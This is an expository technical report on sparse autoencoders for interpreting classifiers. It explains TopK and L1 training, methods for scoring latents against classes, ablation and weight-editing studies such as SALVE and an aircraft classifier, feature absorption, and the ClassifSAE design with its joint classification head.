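# Class-conditioned sparse autoencoders for interpreting classifiers

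## Sparse autoencoders, classifiers and the meaning of joint training

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to study what the larger one computes. It takes the vector of numbers at some internal layer of the larger network, rewrites it as a second, usually much longer vector in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from the few nonzero entries. Each entry of the second vector is called a latent. Researchers hope that a latent will track a concept, a property a person can name, such as "whiskers" or "sports news".

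Most SAEs learn from the activations alone. Researchers then have to find which latents matter for which class, and this search can fail because one concept may be spread over several latents and two training runs can produce different sets of latents. A class-conditioned SAE includes class labels, concept labels or the classifier's own predictions in its training loss, so that some latents represent class-relevant concepts. A post-hoc SAE is trained without labels on a finished network, and its latents are matched to classes afterwards.

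### A classifier cut at one layer

A classifier maps an input, say a photograph or a news story, to one of a fixed list of classes. To attach an SAE, one picks a layer and writes h for the vector of activations there. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, write the classifier as two blocks on either side of this point. The layers before it turn the input x into h, and the layers after it turn h into class scores:

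h = f_before(x), scores = f_after(h)

The cut usually comes late in the network, where little computation remains between h and the decision. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses the 512 numbers that leave the final average-pooling layer of the image classifier ResNet-18, just before the classification head. In a text classifier, every word has its own vector, so Le Bail and colleagues keep only the vector at the position where the network gathers information about the whole sentence. This is the special classification token in models like BERT, or the token just before the label in models that generate text. The network that supplies h is called the backbone.

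The 512 numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because each is the output of a neuron, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In the best-known case, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines as a network representing more concepts than it has dimensions. A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so if there are more concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap, and measuring along one also picks up the others it overlaps with. If each concept is present in few inputs, overlapping concepts rarely appear together, and the overlap does little harm.

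Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation, even without crowding, can make a neuron respond to more than one concept. Two concepts stored along (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so they do not interfere, yet each of the two neurons changes with both.

Recent work disputes how hard individual neurons are to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata revisits InceptionV1, whose last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable, and attributes this to its architecture. After ordinary architectural improvements, with no change in size or training data, Cammarata counts 99–100% of the neurons in that layer as easily interpretable. For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, grant that a neuron often fires on unrelated inputs, but find that it contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once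 in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The need for an SAE therefore depends on the backbone, and the backbone's own neurons are a baseline that an SAE's latents should beat.

### The autoencoder and its sparsity

An SAE has an encoder, which produces the code z, and a decoder, which produces the reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = W_dec z + b′

Here σ is an activation function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If h has d entries and z has m, then W_dec has m columns of d numbers each. These columns form the dictionary, with one direction per latent. The reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active, plus a constant. Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small.

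The squared error alone would not give a readable code, because nothing in it favours zeros. What one would like to limit is L0, the number of latents active on an input. But L0 is a count, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, the original SAEs therefore penalise the L1 norm, the sum of the latents' absolute values:

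loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The coefficient λ sets how much error the SAE may accept for a sparser code. Halving every latent and doubling every dictionary direction would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making the code sparser, so most implementations fix each direction at length one. The L1 norm also penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so latents that should be strongly active come out too weak. This effect, known as shrinkage, is harder to remove.

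TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of the code, setting the rest to zero. L0 therefore cannot exceed k, and the remaining values do not shrink. BatchTopK keeps the B·k largest values across a batch of B inputs, so a complicated input can use more than k latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this batch-wide selection, because otherwise an input's code would depend on the other inputs in its batch.

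All of these variants can leave dead latents, which never or almost never fire. A latent may die because it starts out pointing at a region where few activations lie, because a strong penalty silences it early, or because other latents already cover the common patterns. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and found that about 2% of latents were dead in a dictionary of one million, 35% in one of four million and 65% in one of 34 million. Common remedies are to reinitialize dead latents using badly reconstructed examples, to increase the penalty gradually, or to add an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to do part of the reconstruction.

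Two numbers usually sum up a trained SAE. One is L0, averaged over inputs. The other is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), for which Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, give the formula

FVE = 1 − Σ_j Var(h_j − ĥ_j) / Σ_j Var(h_j)

where j runs over the entries of h. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction up to a constant offset, and an SAE that returned the same average vector for every input would score 0. The two have to be read together, because allowing more active latents makes a high FVE easier. Templeton and colleagues report an FVE of at least 0.65 with fewer than 300 latents active per token. On embeddings of ImageNet photographs, with 16,384 latents and an L0 near 380, Stępień and colleagues measured 0.970 for TopK and 0.973 for BatchTopK. Their L1 version reached 0.899 at a somewhat lower L0 of 346, and part of that gap is probably shrinkage.

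FVE doesn't measure how reconstruction error affects a classifier's output. Some directions may have no effect on the layers after h, so a large error in them is harmless, while a small error in a direction that decides between two classes can change the predicted class. Le Bail and colleagues therefore rely on recovery accuracy, the share of inputs for which f_after(ĥ) gives the same class as f_after(h).

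### A worked example

Suppose an activation has two entries, h = (2, 1), and an SAE has four latents. The encoder uses the four dictionary directions as its weights, with a bias of −1 on every latent, σ is ReLU, and b′ is zero.

| Latent | Dictionary direction | Product with h | After the bias | Code z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
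| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | −1.4 | 0 |

The code is (1, 0, 1.2, 0), so L0 is 2. The decoder adds direction 1 and 1.2 times direction 3 to get ĥ = (1.96, 0.72). The squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. With λ = 0.1, the L1 penalty adds 0.22, bringing the total loss to 0.30.

TopK with k = 1 would keep only latent 3. The reconstruction would then fall to (0.96, 0.72), and the error would rise to 1.16. With these weights, halving the number of active latents makes the error more than fourteen times as large.

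### Adding the class term

A class-conditioned SAE keeps this machinery and adds a term to the loss. Written generally:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·S(z) + μ·C(z, y)

The class y is either the true label or the class that the backbone predicted. The reconstruction error favors a code that preserves the information in h. The sparsity term S favors a code with few active latents. With TopK, σ enforces this limit, so S is dropped or replaced by the auxiliary loss against dead latents. The class term C is small when the active latents fit y, and μ sets the weight of this term. With μ = 0, the model is a post-hoc SAE. If only C remained, the encoder would be an ordinary classifier on top of h, and the loss would not require it to preserve anything about the input beyond its class.

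The example shows how the terms conflict. Suppose latent 3 is reserved for "cat" and latent 4 for "dog", and let C be the cross-entropy of a softmax over those two latents, meaning the negative logarithm of the correct class's share. If the two latents have the values 1.2 and 0, the softmax gives "cat" a share of 0.77 and "dog" a share of 0.23. The class loss is then 0.26 if the input is a cat and 1.46 if it is a dog.

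If we raise latent 4 to 1 for the dog and leave everything else unchanged, the class loss drops by about 0.67, to 0.80. But the reconstruction moves to (1.36, 1.52), so the squared error rises from 0.08 to 0.68, and the L1 penalty grows by 0.10. The change therefore raises the total loss at μ = 1 but lowers it at μ = 2. Real training can also turn direction 4 towards the activations that dogs produce, or lower the other latents to compensate. Where it cannot find a code that is good for both reconstruction and classification, a larger μ means worse reconstruction.

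If two of four latents are reserved for classes, the other two are free latents, which have no class role and encode whatever else is needed for reconstruction. Many designs divide the latents this way, with far more free latents than class latents.

### Three things called joint training

The term "joint training", common in papers on class-conditioned SAEs, covers setups that differ in what the class signal can change.

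In one arrangement, the SAE trains together with a small classifier, the joint head, which takes some or all of the latents as input. Le Bail and colleagues run the frozen backbone over the dataset, store each h with the class that the backbone predicted, and then train the SAE and the head on the stored pairs. The head learns to predict the stored class from its latents. The gradient of its loss also updates the encoder, whereas fitting a classifier to a finished SAE would leave the latents unchanged.

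Labels can also act on chosen latents directly, without a head, as in the cat and dog example. *SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) assigns each concept a latent and adds a loss that falls as this latent becomes more active on inputs containing the concept. It uses an image generator rather than a classifier, but the loss needs only labelled activations. Some methods fall between this approach and a joint head. *AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a softmax loss to tie latents to labelled relations such as "birth city", and also trains a small head to predict the answer to the question from the same latents. Stępień and colleagues learn a table of affinities between latents and classes that can serve as a classifier, without fitting a separate one.

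The word "joint" also doesn't specify the training schedule. Le Bail and colleagues, like Stępień and colleagues, use one combined objective. Yang and colleagues first train the SAE without labels and strengthen the class terms later, because using the full objective from the start could destabilize the link between concepts and latents. Cassano and colleagues also begin without labels.

When the backbone is frozen, training the SAE doesn't affect the original classifier's accuracy, with or without a head. The classifier's predictions can change only if ĥ replaces h as its input. "Frozen" here means frozen while the SAE trains. Yang and colleagues fine-tune their backbone, the language model GPT-2, on the task beforehand.

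Joint training means something different when the backbone also learns through the sparse layer. The sparse code is then part of the path from input to output, and the task loss updates the weights on both sides of it. *TopK Language Models* (2025) describes a similar design, a transformer language model with built-in TopK activations that needs no separate SAE afterwards. These models perform competitively with moderate increases in size. A classifier built this way risks losing accuracy, and its latents explain the new network, which may work differently from the one the user wanted to understand. Most class-conditioned SAEs avoid these problems by keeping the backbone frozen.

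The names for these autoencoders aren't settled either. Cassano and colleagues write "supervised" sparse autoencoder, Yang and colleagues "concept-aligned", and Stępień and colleagues "class-aligned", and none of these words reliably indicates whether there is a joint head. This report calls the units latents, but these papers call them features, neurons, slots or coordinates, sometimes using two of those names in the same paper.

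## Finding class-relevant latents after training

A researcher builds a post-hoc SAE by running the frozen classifier over a dataset, storing the activation h for every input, and training the SAE on the stored vectors. To find class-relevant latents after training, the researcher encodes a set of labelled inputs, scores every latent against every class, and keeps the highest-scoring latents for each class. The researcher then looks at the inputs that activate each of these latents most strongly, guesses which concept those inputs share, and ablates the latent to see whether the classifier's output changes.

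Scoring rules out most latent-class pairs before a person looks at any. An SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, has over 16 million such pairs, and a person will look at perhaps a few hundred.

### Scoring latents against classes

The simplest score is the mean activation of latent i over the set D_c of inputs from class c:

m(i, c) = (1/|D_c|) Σ z_i(x), summed over the inputs x in D_c

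*SALVE* finds the dominant latent of each class using each latent's mean activation over inputs in that class. But a latent that is strongly active on all inputs also has a high mean, so it makes sense to subtract its mean over inputs outside the class. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) ranks latents by the absolute value of this difference.

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, normalise before they subtract. Their method removes unwanted concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion, but the rule works equally well on a classifier's activations:

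score(i, c) = m(i, c) / Σ_j m(j, c) − m(i, ¬c) / Σ_j m(j, ¬c)

¬c stands for the inputs without the concept, and each fraction is the latent's share of all the activation in the code. A class that makes the whole code more active therefore doesn't raise every latent's score. Cywiński and Deja compute the score at each step of image generation and select the latents that score above a tuned percentile. Most latents score close to zero.

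Pointwise mutual information (PMI) ignores how strongly a latent fires and counts only how often:

PMI(i, c) = log [ P(i active | c) / P(i active) ]

A PMI of zero means the latent fires as often on the class as on the whole dataset. With natural logarithms, a PMI of 0.69 means it fires twice as often on the class. In an idealised case, the class matrix that Stępień and colleagues learn during training converges to a PMI table with a cutoff.

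Suppose we have 100 photographs of cats, 100 other photographs, and an SAE with four latents. Latent A responds to fine texture and fires on every photograph. B responds to whiskers, C to hairless cats and D to wheels.

| Latent | Fires on cats | Fires on others | Mean, cats | Mean, others | Normalised difference | PMI with "cat" | Accuracy from firing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0 | 50% |
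| B | 80 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 87.5% |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 52% |
| D | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.27 | −∞ | 75% |

The rules rank different latents first for "cat". Mean activation and the plain difference in means both rank A first, because it fires more strongly on cats even though it fires everywhere. The normalised difference ranks B first. PMI narrowly ranks C first, although C fires on only four cats. Any latent that never fires outside the class gets the highest possible PMI, however few members of the class it covers. A minimum firing rate, or a stricter cutoff for rare latents, would exclude C.

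PMI estimates can also be unstable. Stępień and colleagues computed a PMI table for several ordinary SAEs on ImageNet's training images and again on its validation images, then compared each latent's top classes. The F1 score between the two tables, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.18 for a TopK SAE and 0.68 for one with an L1 penalty. Some of the disagreement is probably sampling noise, since the validation set has only 50 images per class.

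A sparse probe scores several latents together, using a logistic regression that predicts the class from k latents, with k often between 1 and about 100. The researcher first chooses the k latents. Kantamneni and colleagues take those with the largest difference in means. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, fit a regression with an L1 penalty to all latents and keep the k with the largest weights. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mutual information between a latent's firing and the class, which averages over all inputs, so a latent like C scores low. Raising k shows how many latents are needed to predict the class. If accuracy jumps between k = 1 and k = 2, the second latent carries information about the class that the first one lacks.

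### Removing a latent

A high score is only a correlation. The usual test of whether the classifier depends on a latent is to set it to zero, decode the changed code, and run the remaining layers on the result. But this swaps h for a reconstruction, so the output also changes because of the reconstruction error. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give an edit that keeps the error in place:

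h′ = h + W_dec (z′ − z)

where z′ is the code after the edit. In the worked example of the previous section, h was (2, 1), and latent 3 had the value 1.2 and the direction (0.8, 0.6). Removing it this way gives (1.04, 0.28), while decoding the edited code gives (1, 0). The gap between the two is the original reconstruction error.

Even a clean ablation can be misleading. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, removing a latent that the network uses may change nothing if the network has redundant pathways. An edit can also change the answer through a pathway that was inactive before the edit.

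### An aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, carried out the whole procedure on an image classifier. The backbone is ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, fine-tuned to sort cropped photographs into 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% test accuracy. Just before the final average pooling, each photograph yields 49 activation vectors of 768 dimensions, one for each position in a 7 × 7 grid. Sharma trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on these vectors, using ReLU and an L1 penalty. Its FVE is 0.998, but Sharma does not report L0, so it is hard to say how sparse the code is.

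For each latent, Sharma collected the 50 test patches with the highest activations, and looked through the 100 latents whose top patches activated most strongly. Sharma chose eight of these by hand for the ablations because they were readable and varied. One fires mainly on rear landing gear, and all of its top patches come from the Boeing 737. Another fires on the struts between the wings of biplanes, with 98% of its top patches from the DH-82. A third fires on the fairings that cover the flap mechanism, and its top patches are spread over more families, with the most common making up 36%. None of the eight fires only on its named part; the landing-gear latent, for example, also fires on engines. The class percentages also need caution, because a test set of about 1,000 photographs has only around 14 per family on average, and many of the 50 patches may come from the same few photographs.

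To test the latents, Sharma then blurred the image where the latent fired. Blurring a single patch changed the predicted family in 1.5% of cases, against 0.5% for a random patch. Blurring the surrounding 3 × 3 block changed it in 22.0% of cases, against 4.5% for a random block. Sharma also set the latent to zero at all 49 positions. This lowered the score of the correct class by 0.098 on average compared with the unedited reconstruction, whereas blurring the 3 × 3 block had lowered it by 4.5. Zeroing a random latent had almost no effect, and neither kind of zeroing changed any prediction.

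So these latents mark places in the image that matter to the classifier, but no single latent determines its decision. Sharma's explanation is that the evidence for a family is spread across many latents and positions. The results are consistent with this, but the two tests don't measure the same thing, because blurring a block also removes whatever other latents respond to there. Removing related latents as a group would test this explanation better, and Sharma leaves that to future work.

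### Editing the classifier's weights

*SALVE* got much larger effects from single latents. Its main backbone is a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. The SAE has an L1 penalty but no ReLU, so its latents can be negative and are rarely exactly zero. Even so, one latent dominates the mean activations for each class.

To see what a latent responds to, *SALVE* adapts Grad-CAM, a standard method for drawing a heat map of the image regions that contribute to a class score. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a convolutional layer by the gradient of the class score. The adapted version, Grad-FAM, uses the gradient of the latent's activation instead and keeps the absolute value because latents can be positive or negative. On a photograph of a golf ball, the heat map for the dominant latent covers the whole ball, another highlights its dimpled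 surface, and two more highlight parts of the club.

The intervention changes the classifier permanently. Let w_ij be the weight from entry j of h to class i in the final layer, and c_j the j-th entry of the latent's dictionary direction. To suppress the latent, *SALVE* replaces each weight with

w′_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|)

where α sets the strength of the edit. A plus sign in place of the minus enhances the latent. Suppressing the dominant latent for "church" brought the accuracy on churches close to zero and left the other nine classes largely intact. For a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball, the prediction switched from church to golf ball.

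The critical suppression threshold, α_crit, measures how much a single prediction depends on the latent's direction. It is the value of α at which the class score, without its bias term, falls to zero:

Σ_j w_ij · max(0, 1 − α|c_j|) · h_j = 0

If no weight has reached zero yet, the equation is linear in α and gives

α_crit ≈ Σ_j w_ij h_j / Σ_j |c_j| w_ij h_j

For h = (2, 1), weights (3, 1) and direction (0.8, 0.6), the score is 7 and the denominator is 5.4, so the estimate is 1.30. But the first weight reaches zero at α = 1.25, and the second only at 1.67, which is the exact threshold. The approximation holds for most samples with ResNet-18 but usually fails for a vision transformer, where it gives a value well below the exact threshold.

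Differences in the data and the edits help explain why suppressing one latent disabled a class in *SALVE*, while zeroing one changed no predictions in the aircraft study. Imagenette has ten classes that look very different from one another, and its SAE finds roughly one strong latent for each. Zeroing a latent removes only that latent's contribution to h, whereas *SALVE* weakens every weight attached to an entry of h that the latent's direction uses, including what other latents contribute through that entry. Its result therefore shows that the direction matters to the class, but not that the class depends on this particular latent. *SALVE* also compares its edit with a version of ROME, a weight-editing method that works from one example image. ROME suppressed the class about as well, so the effect does not require an SAE.

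The pattern is weaker on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. One latent is mainly tied to the aquarium fish class, but another is active on the baby, boy and girl classes. Strong edits also do more damage to other classes.

### Latents as inputs to a new classifier

Post-hoc latents can also replace h as the input to a new classifier. The encoder computes them from h, so they can't contain information about the class that h lacks. They could still help if they make the class easier to learn from few or noisy examples.

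Anthropic tried this in 2024, in work it described as preliminary. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. On synthetic prompts, taking each latent's maximum over the prompt worked about as well as using raw activations, or slightly better. On a dataset labelled "human", using only the last token worked better. The clearest gain came on prompts translated into other languages and encodings, where the latents reached an AUC (the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations. Bricken and colleagues still called raw activations a strong baseline.

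Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, summed each latent's values over all tokens of a text, and replaced the sum with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on all of these binary values outperformed both a probe on the last token's activation and a classifier based on word counts. The tasks included detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

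Kantamneni and colleagues found almost no benefit from SAE probes. They collected 113 binary classification datasets and built sparse probes from the last token's latents in Gemma 2 9B. To imitate a practitioner's choice, they used validation data to pick the best method for each dataset, first from five ordinary methods and then from those five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the SAE probe was selected on 14 datasets, and adding it slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also gave almost no benefit when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. When the test data differed from the training data, they often did worse than plain logistic regression.

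The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes on the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the figure fell to 8.7%. Gallifant and colleagues also used the whole text for the latents but only one token for the hidden-state baseline, which may explain some of the latents' advantage. Bricken and colleagues pooled their baseline across tokens, but they took the maximum of each entry of h, which Kantamneni and colleagues found to work poorly.

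Baselines may not fully explain why the two 2025 studies got different results. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the studies also differ in their data, classifiers and ways of selecting latents, and that nobody has matched all of these. The selection method can change results even within one study. When Gallifant and colleagues tested toxicity detection across languages, the full set of latents gave the best peak results, but a few latents chosen by difference in means did better on average.

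Newer SAEs haven't changed the result much. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) beats older ones on a standard benchmark, but only marginally on the 113 datasets. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), probes on SAE codes and on raw activations tie at 92.21. Replacing the encoder with a slower procedure that searches for the best sparse code for each input raises the SAE score to 92.38, so the encoder may be losing a little information. For image backbones, *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) trained probes on 100 classes. For two of three backbones, accuracy was above 90% in nearly all cases, including for probes on SAE latents. The sparse code can therefore keep most of the class information. There is little reason to prefer it to h for accurate predictions alone, but its latents are easier to inspect.

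### How a concept can escape the search

All the scoring rules assume that the dictionary contains a latent for the concept, but sometimes the concept is divided among several latents, which is called feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues looked in language-model SAEs for latents that represent a word's first letter, and in one SAE they found two for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. A search for the single best latent would find only half of the concept. Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds both latents, and a sparse probe helps because its performance rises sharply when k, the number of latents it uses, goes from 1 to 2.

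Absorption, in which a narrow latent takes over part of a broader concept, is harder to notice. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to fire on words starting with S, but not on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", fired instead. Its dictionary direction contained some of the "starts with S" direction. When they removed this component, ablating the latent no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter.

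The sparsity term rewards this. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present at strength one. Two separate latents reconstruct the activation perfectly, with an L0 of 2 and an L1 norm of 2. A single latent pointing along their sum does so with an L0 of 1 and an L1 norm of √2, about 1.41. Since "short" never occurs without "starts with S", the merged latent fits whenever "short" is present. Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known concepts. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only together with another.

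They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity didn't remove it. Image classes are often nested in the same way. A latent for "cat" could stop firing on Siamese cats if a Siamese latent fired instead, and this would be hard to detect from the scores. Latent B in the example above misses 20 of 100 cats, and we can't tell from its row of the table whether this is due to absorption or to whiskers being hidden in the photographs.

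A concept may also have no latent, even though h contains it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a network that processes signals from a neutrino detector. A linear probe on the full activation predicts whether the estimate of a particle's direction is far off, with an AUC of 0.925, but no single latent passes the study's tests for this property.

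Finally, the latents found depend on the random seed. Stępień and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained with different seeds produced substantially different dictionaries, so a list of class-relevant latents from one run is of little use for the next. The effect of an intervention can be more stable than the latents. *SALVE* trained ten SAEs that differed only in their random initialisation and data order. Each learned different latents, but suppressing the dominant latent for "church" gave almost the same curve of accuracy against α every time.

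Stępień and colleagues argue that nothing in unsupervised training prevents these failures. They also argue that people who want to edit a class usually know in advance which class it is, so if labels are available, they might as well use them to train the dictionary.

### Concepts nobody labelled

The argument for leaving labels out is that they cover only what somebody thought to record. Imagenette has no label for towers, but *SALVE* found a latent that activates on both church towers and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, slightly raised it on chain saws, and barely affected it on churches, which the classifier can presumably recognise by other signs. A researcher who looked only for the best latent for each class could easily have missed this latent.

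Unlabelled latents can also expose faults in the data. Bricken and colleagues found that their classifier relied on a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as a request for 2,000 words with headers in italics. Such requests were mostly harmless in the synthetic training data, so the classifier learned to treat the formatting as a sign of harmlessness. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of human and AI-written texts, where one of the best latents fired mainly on punctuation. The AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones more often ended in a space.

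Their other example is CoLA, a widely used collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent fired on many sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label on 25%. A logistic regression on raw activations could also identify both these errors and the punctuation flaw, so an SAE wasn't strictly necessary. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single latent matched the corrected labels considerably more often than the regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels. The SAE had been trained without them. Adding a class term trained on the same labels would have pushed the SAE's latents towards the errors too.

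## Reserving a block of latents for a joint classifier

Le Bail and colleagues designed ClassifSAE for language models that classify texts. It brings class information into training by reserving a small block of latents for a classifier that learns alongside the SAE. This classifier learns to predict the language model's own labels, so an error in the dataset affects the latents only if the language model has learned it too. The final version of the paper appeared in March 2026 in the proceedings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

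### The split code

ClassifSAE uses one activation vector per text. For a generative model, the prompt contains the text and a numbered list of classes, such as 0 for world news and 1 for sports, so the model can answer with a single token. The SAE receives the activation h from the second-to-last transformer block at the last token before the answer. Le Bail and colleagues avoid the final layer because its activations often reflect little beyond the class.

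The encoder turns h into a code twice as long, and TopK keeps the ten largest entries. In the language model Pythia-1B, h has 2,048 entries, so the SAE has 4,096 latents. A fixed block of 20, called z_class, holds the class latents, and the others are free latents. The choice of these 20 is arbitrary because the latents are interchangeable before training. The decoder takes the whole code as input, while the joint head takes only z_class.

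The head is a single linear layer with a bias, followed by a softmax. Le Bail and colleagues tried more complex heads and found no improvement, which they attribute to the classes already being well separated in the SAE's code at this layer. The full loss has three parts:

L = λ₁ L_SAE + λ₂ L_class + λ₃ L_sparse

L_SAE is the squared reconstruction error, divided by the squared distance of h from the batch mean, plus an auxiliary loss that discourages dead latents. L_class is the head's cross-entropy, −log p_ŷ, where ŷ is the label the language model predicted. L_sparse penalises latents that fire on too many texts.

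The small block forces the SAE to concentrate the information the head uses in a few latents. But no term in the loss removes class information from the free latents. They may well contain some, since class differences are part of the variation in h that the SAE has to reconstruct.

Le Bail and colleagues found that the other loss terms can overwhelm the signal from the classifier head, so they reduce λ₁ and λ₃ linearly to zero by the last epoch and keep λ₂ constant. Near the end of training, the class loss therefore dominates and little keeps the reconstruction accurate.

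### How the class signal reaches the encoder

The head computes a score for each class c:

o_c = Σ_j w_cj z_j + b_c

The softmax turns these scores into probabilities p_c. For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to o_c is p_c − y_c, where y_c is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. Latent j contributes to every score through its weights, so by the chain rule

∂L_class/∂z_j = Σ_c (p_c − y_c) w_cj

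Suppose there are two classes, the head gives them probabilities (0.7, 0.3), and class 1 is the target. A latent with weight 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 2 has the gradient

(0.7 − 1) × 1 + (0.3 − 0) × (−1) = −0.6

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises this latent by changing the encoder. If h = (2, 1), the gradient for the latent's row of encoder weights is −0.6 × (2, 1). With a step size of 0.1 and λ₂ = 1, the row changes by (0.12, 0.06) and the bias by 0.06. On the same text, the latent will then be higher by 0.12 × 2 + 0.06 × 1 + 0.06 = 0.36. It also rises on other texts whose activations point in a similar direction, which is how a latent can come to represent something that many texts in a class share.

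The terms p_c − y_c sum to zero across classes, so a latent with equal weights for all classes gets no class signal, however active it is. The signal also shrinks once the head assigns high probability to the correct class. In the example, the gradient goes from −0.6 to −0.02 when the probabilities are (0.99, 0.01).

TopK further restricts the signal from the class loss. On each text, it keeps the ten largest latents from the 20 class latents and some 4,000 free latents. It sets the rest to zero, and they pass no gradient back, the same rule that Stępień and colleagues give for standard BatchTopK. If no class latent is among the ten, the head's output depends only on its bias, and the class loss can't change the encoder on that text. The class loss can therefore strengthen or weaken class latents that are already active, but the reconstruction loss, the dead-latent loss or updates from similar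 texts must first activate them.

### Limiting how often a latent fires

Le Bail and colleagues noticed that some latents fired on a very large share of the texts and were strongly correlated with one another. They suspect this happens because the datasets are small, so the SAE trains on the same texts repeatedly. Their runs used ten million training activations, or about 83 passes over the news dataset and 400 over the film reviews.

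Their remedy is a target γ for the largest share of texts on which a latent should fire. In a batch of B texts, each latent may fire freely on the T = ⌊γB⌋ texts where it is most active. The penalty adds up its activations on all the others:

L_sparse = Σ_j Σ |z_j(x_i)|, where the inner sum leaves out latent j's top T texts

Suppose a batch has 10 texts and the target rate is 0.1, so that T = 1. If a latent has the values 3, 2 and 0.5 on three texts and zero on the other seven, the rate penalty ignores the 3 and equals 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. An L1 penalty would be 5.5 and would push all three activations towards zero, while the rate penalty pushes only the two weaker ones. Le Bail and colleagues chose a penalty over a hard cutoff because a random batch may contain many texts with the same concept.

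All the paper's experiments use γ = 0.1, so in a batch of 500 texts, a latent can fire on only 50 without a penalty. The news dataset has four classes of equal size, so about 125 of those texts belong to each class. A latent for sports news in general would exceed the limit by about 75 texts, and the penalty is lower if several latents cover different parts of the class. The previous section treated such splitting as an obstacle to finding a concept. Here it is useful if the parts correspond to topics that a person can name, since a latent that only repeated the class label would explain little. But if one concept really is present in a quarter of the texts, the penalty discourages representing it with one latent.

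### Measuring recovery, influence and coherence

For the evaluation, Le Bail and colleagues set every free latent to zero and decode the 20 class latents alone. They then measure recovery accuracy, the share of predictions that stay the same when this partial reconstruction replaces h. The test doesn't use the joint head, and the loss doesn't train the partial reconstruction directly, because L_SAE uses the whole code and L_class goes through the head instead of the decoder. High recovery is therefore evidence that the block contains what the model needs.

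The label-flip rate measures the influence of latent j by how often setting it to zero changes the label predicted from the reconstruction. The global rate averages this over all texts, and the conditional rate only over texts where j is active. If a latent fires on 100 of 1,000 texts and removing it changes the label on 30 of them, its global rate is 3% and its conditional rate is 30%. If it fired on all 1,000 texts and removing it still changed 30 labels, both rates would be 3%. Le Bail and colleagues mainly report the conditional rate, since the global rate is low for latents that matter a lot but only on a few texts.

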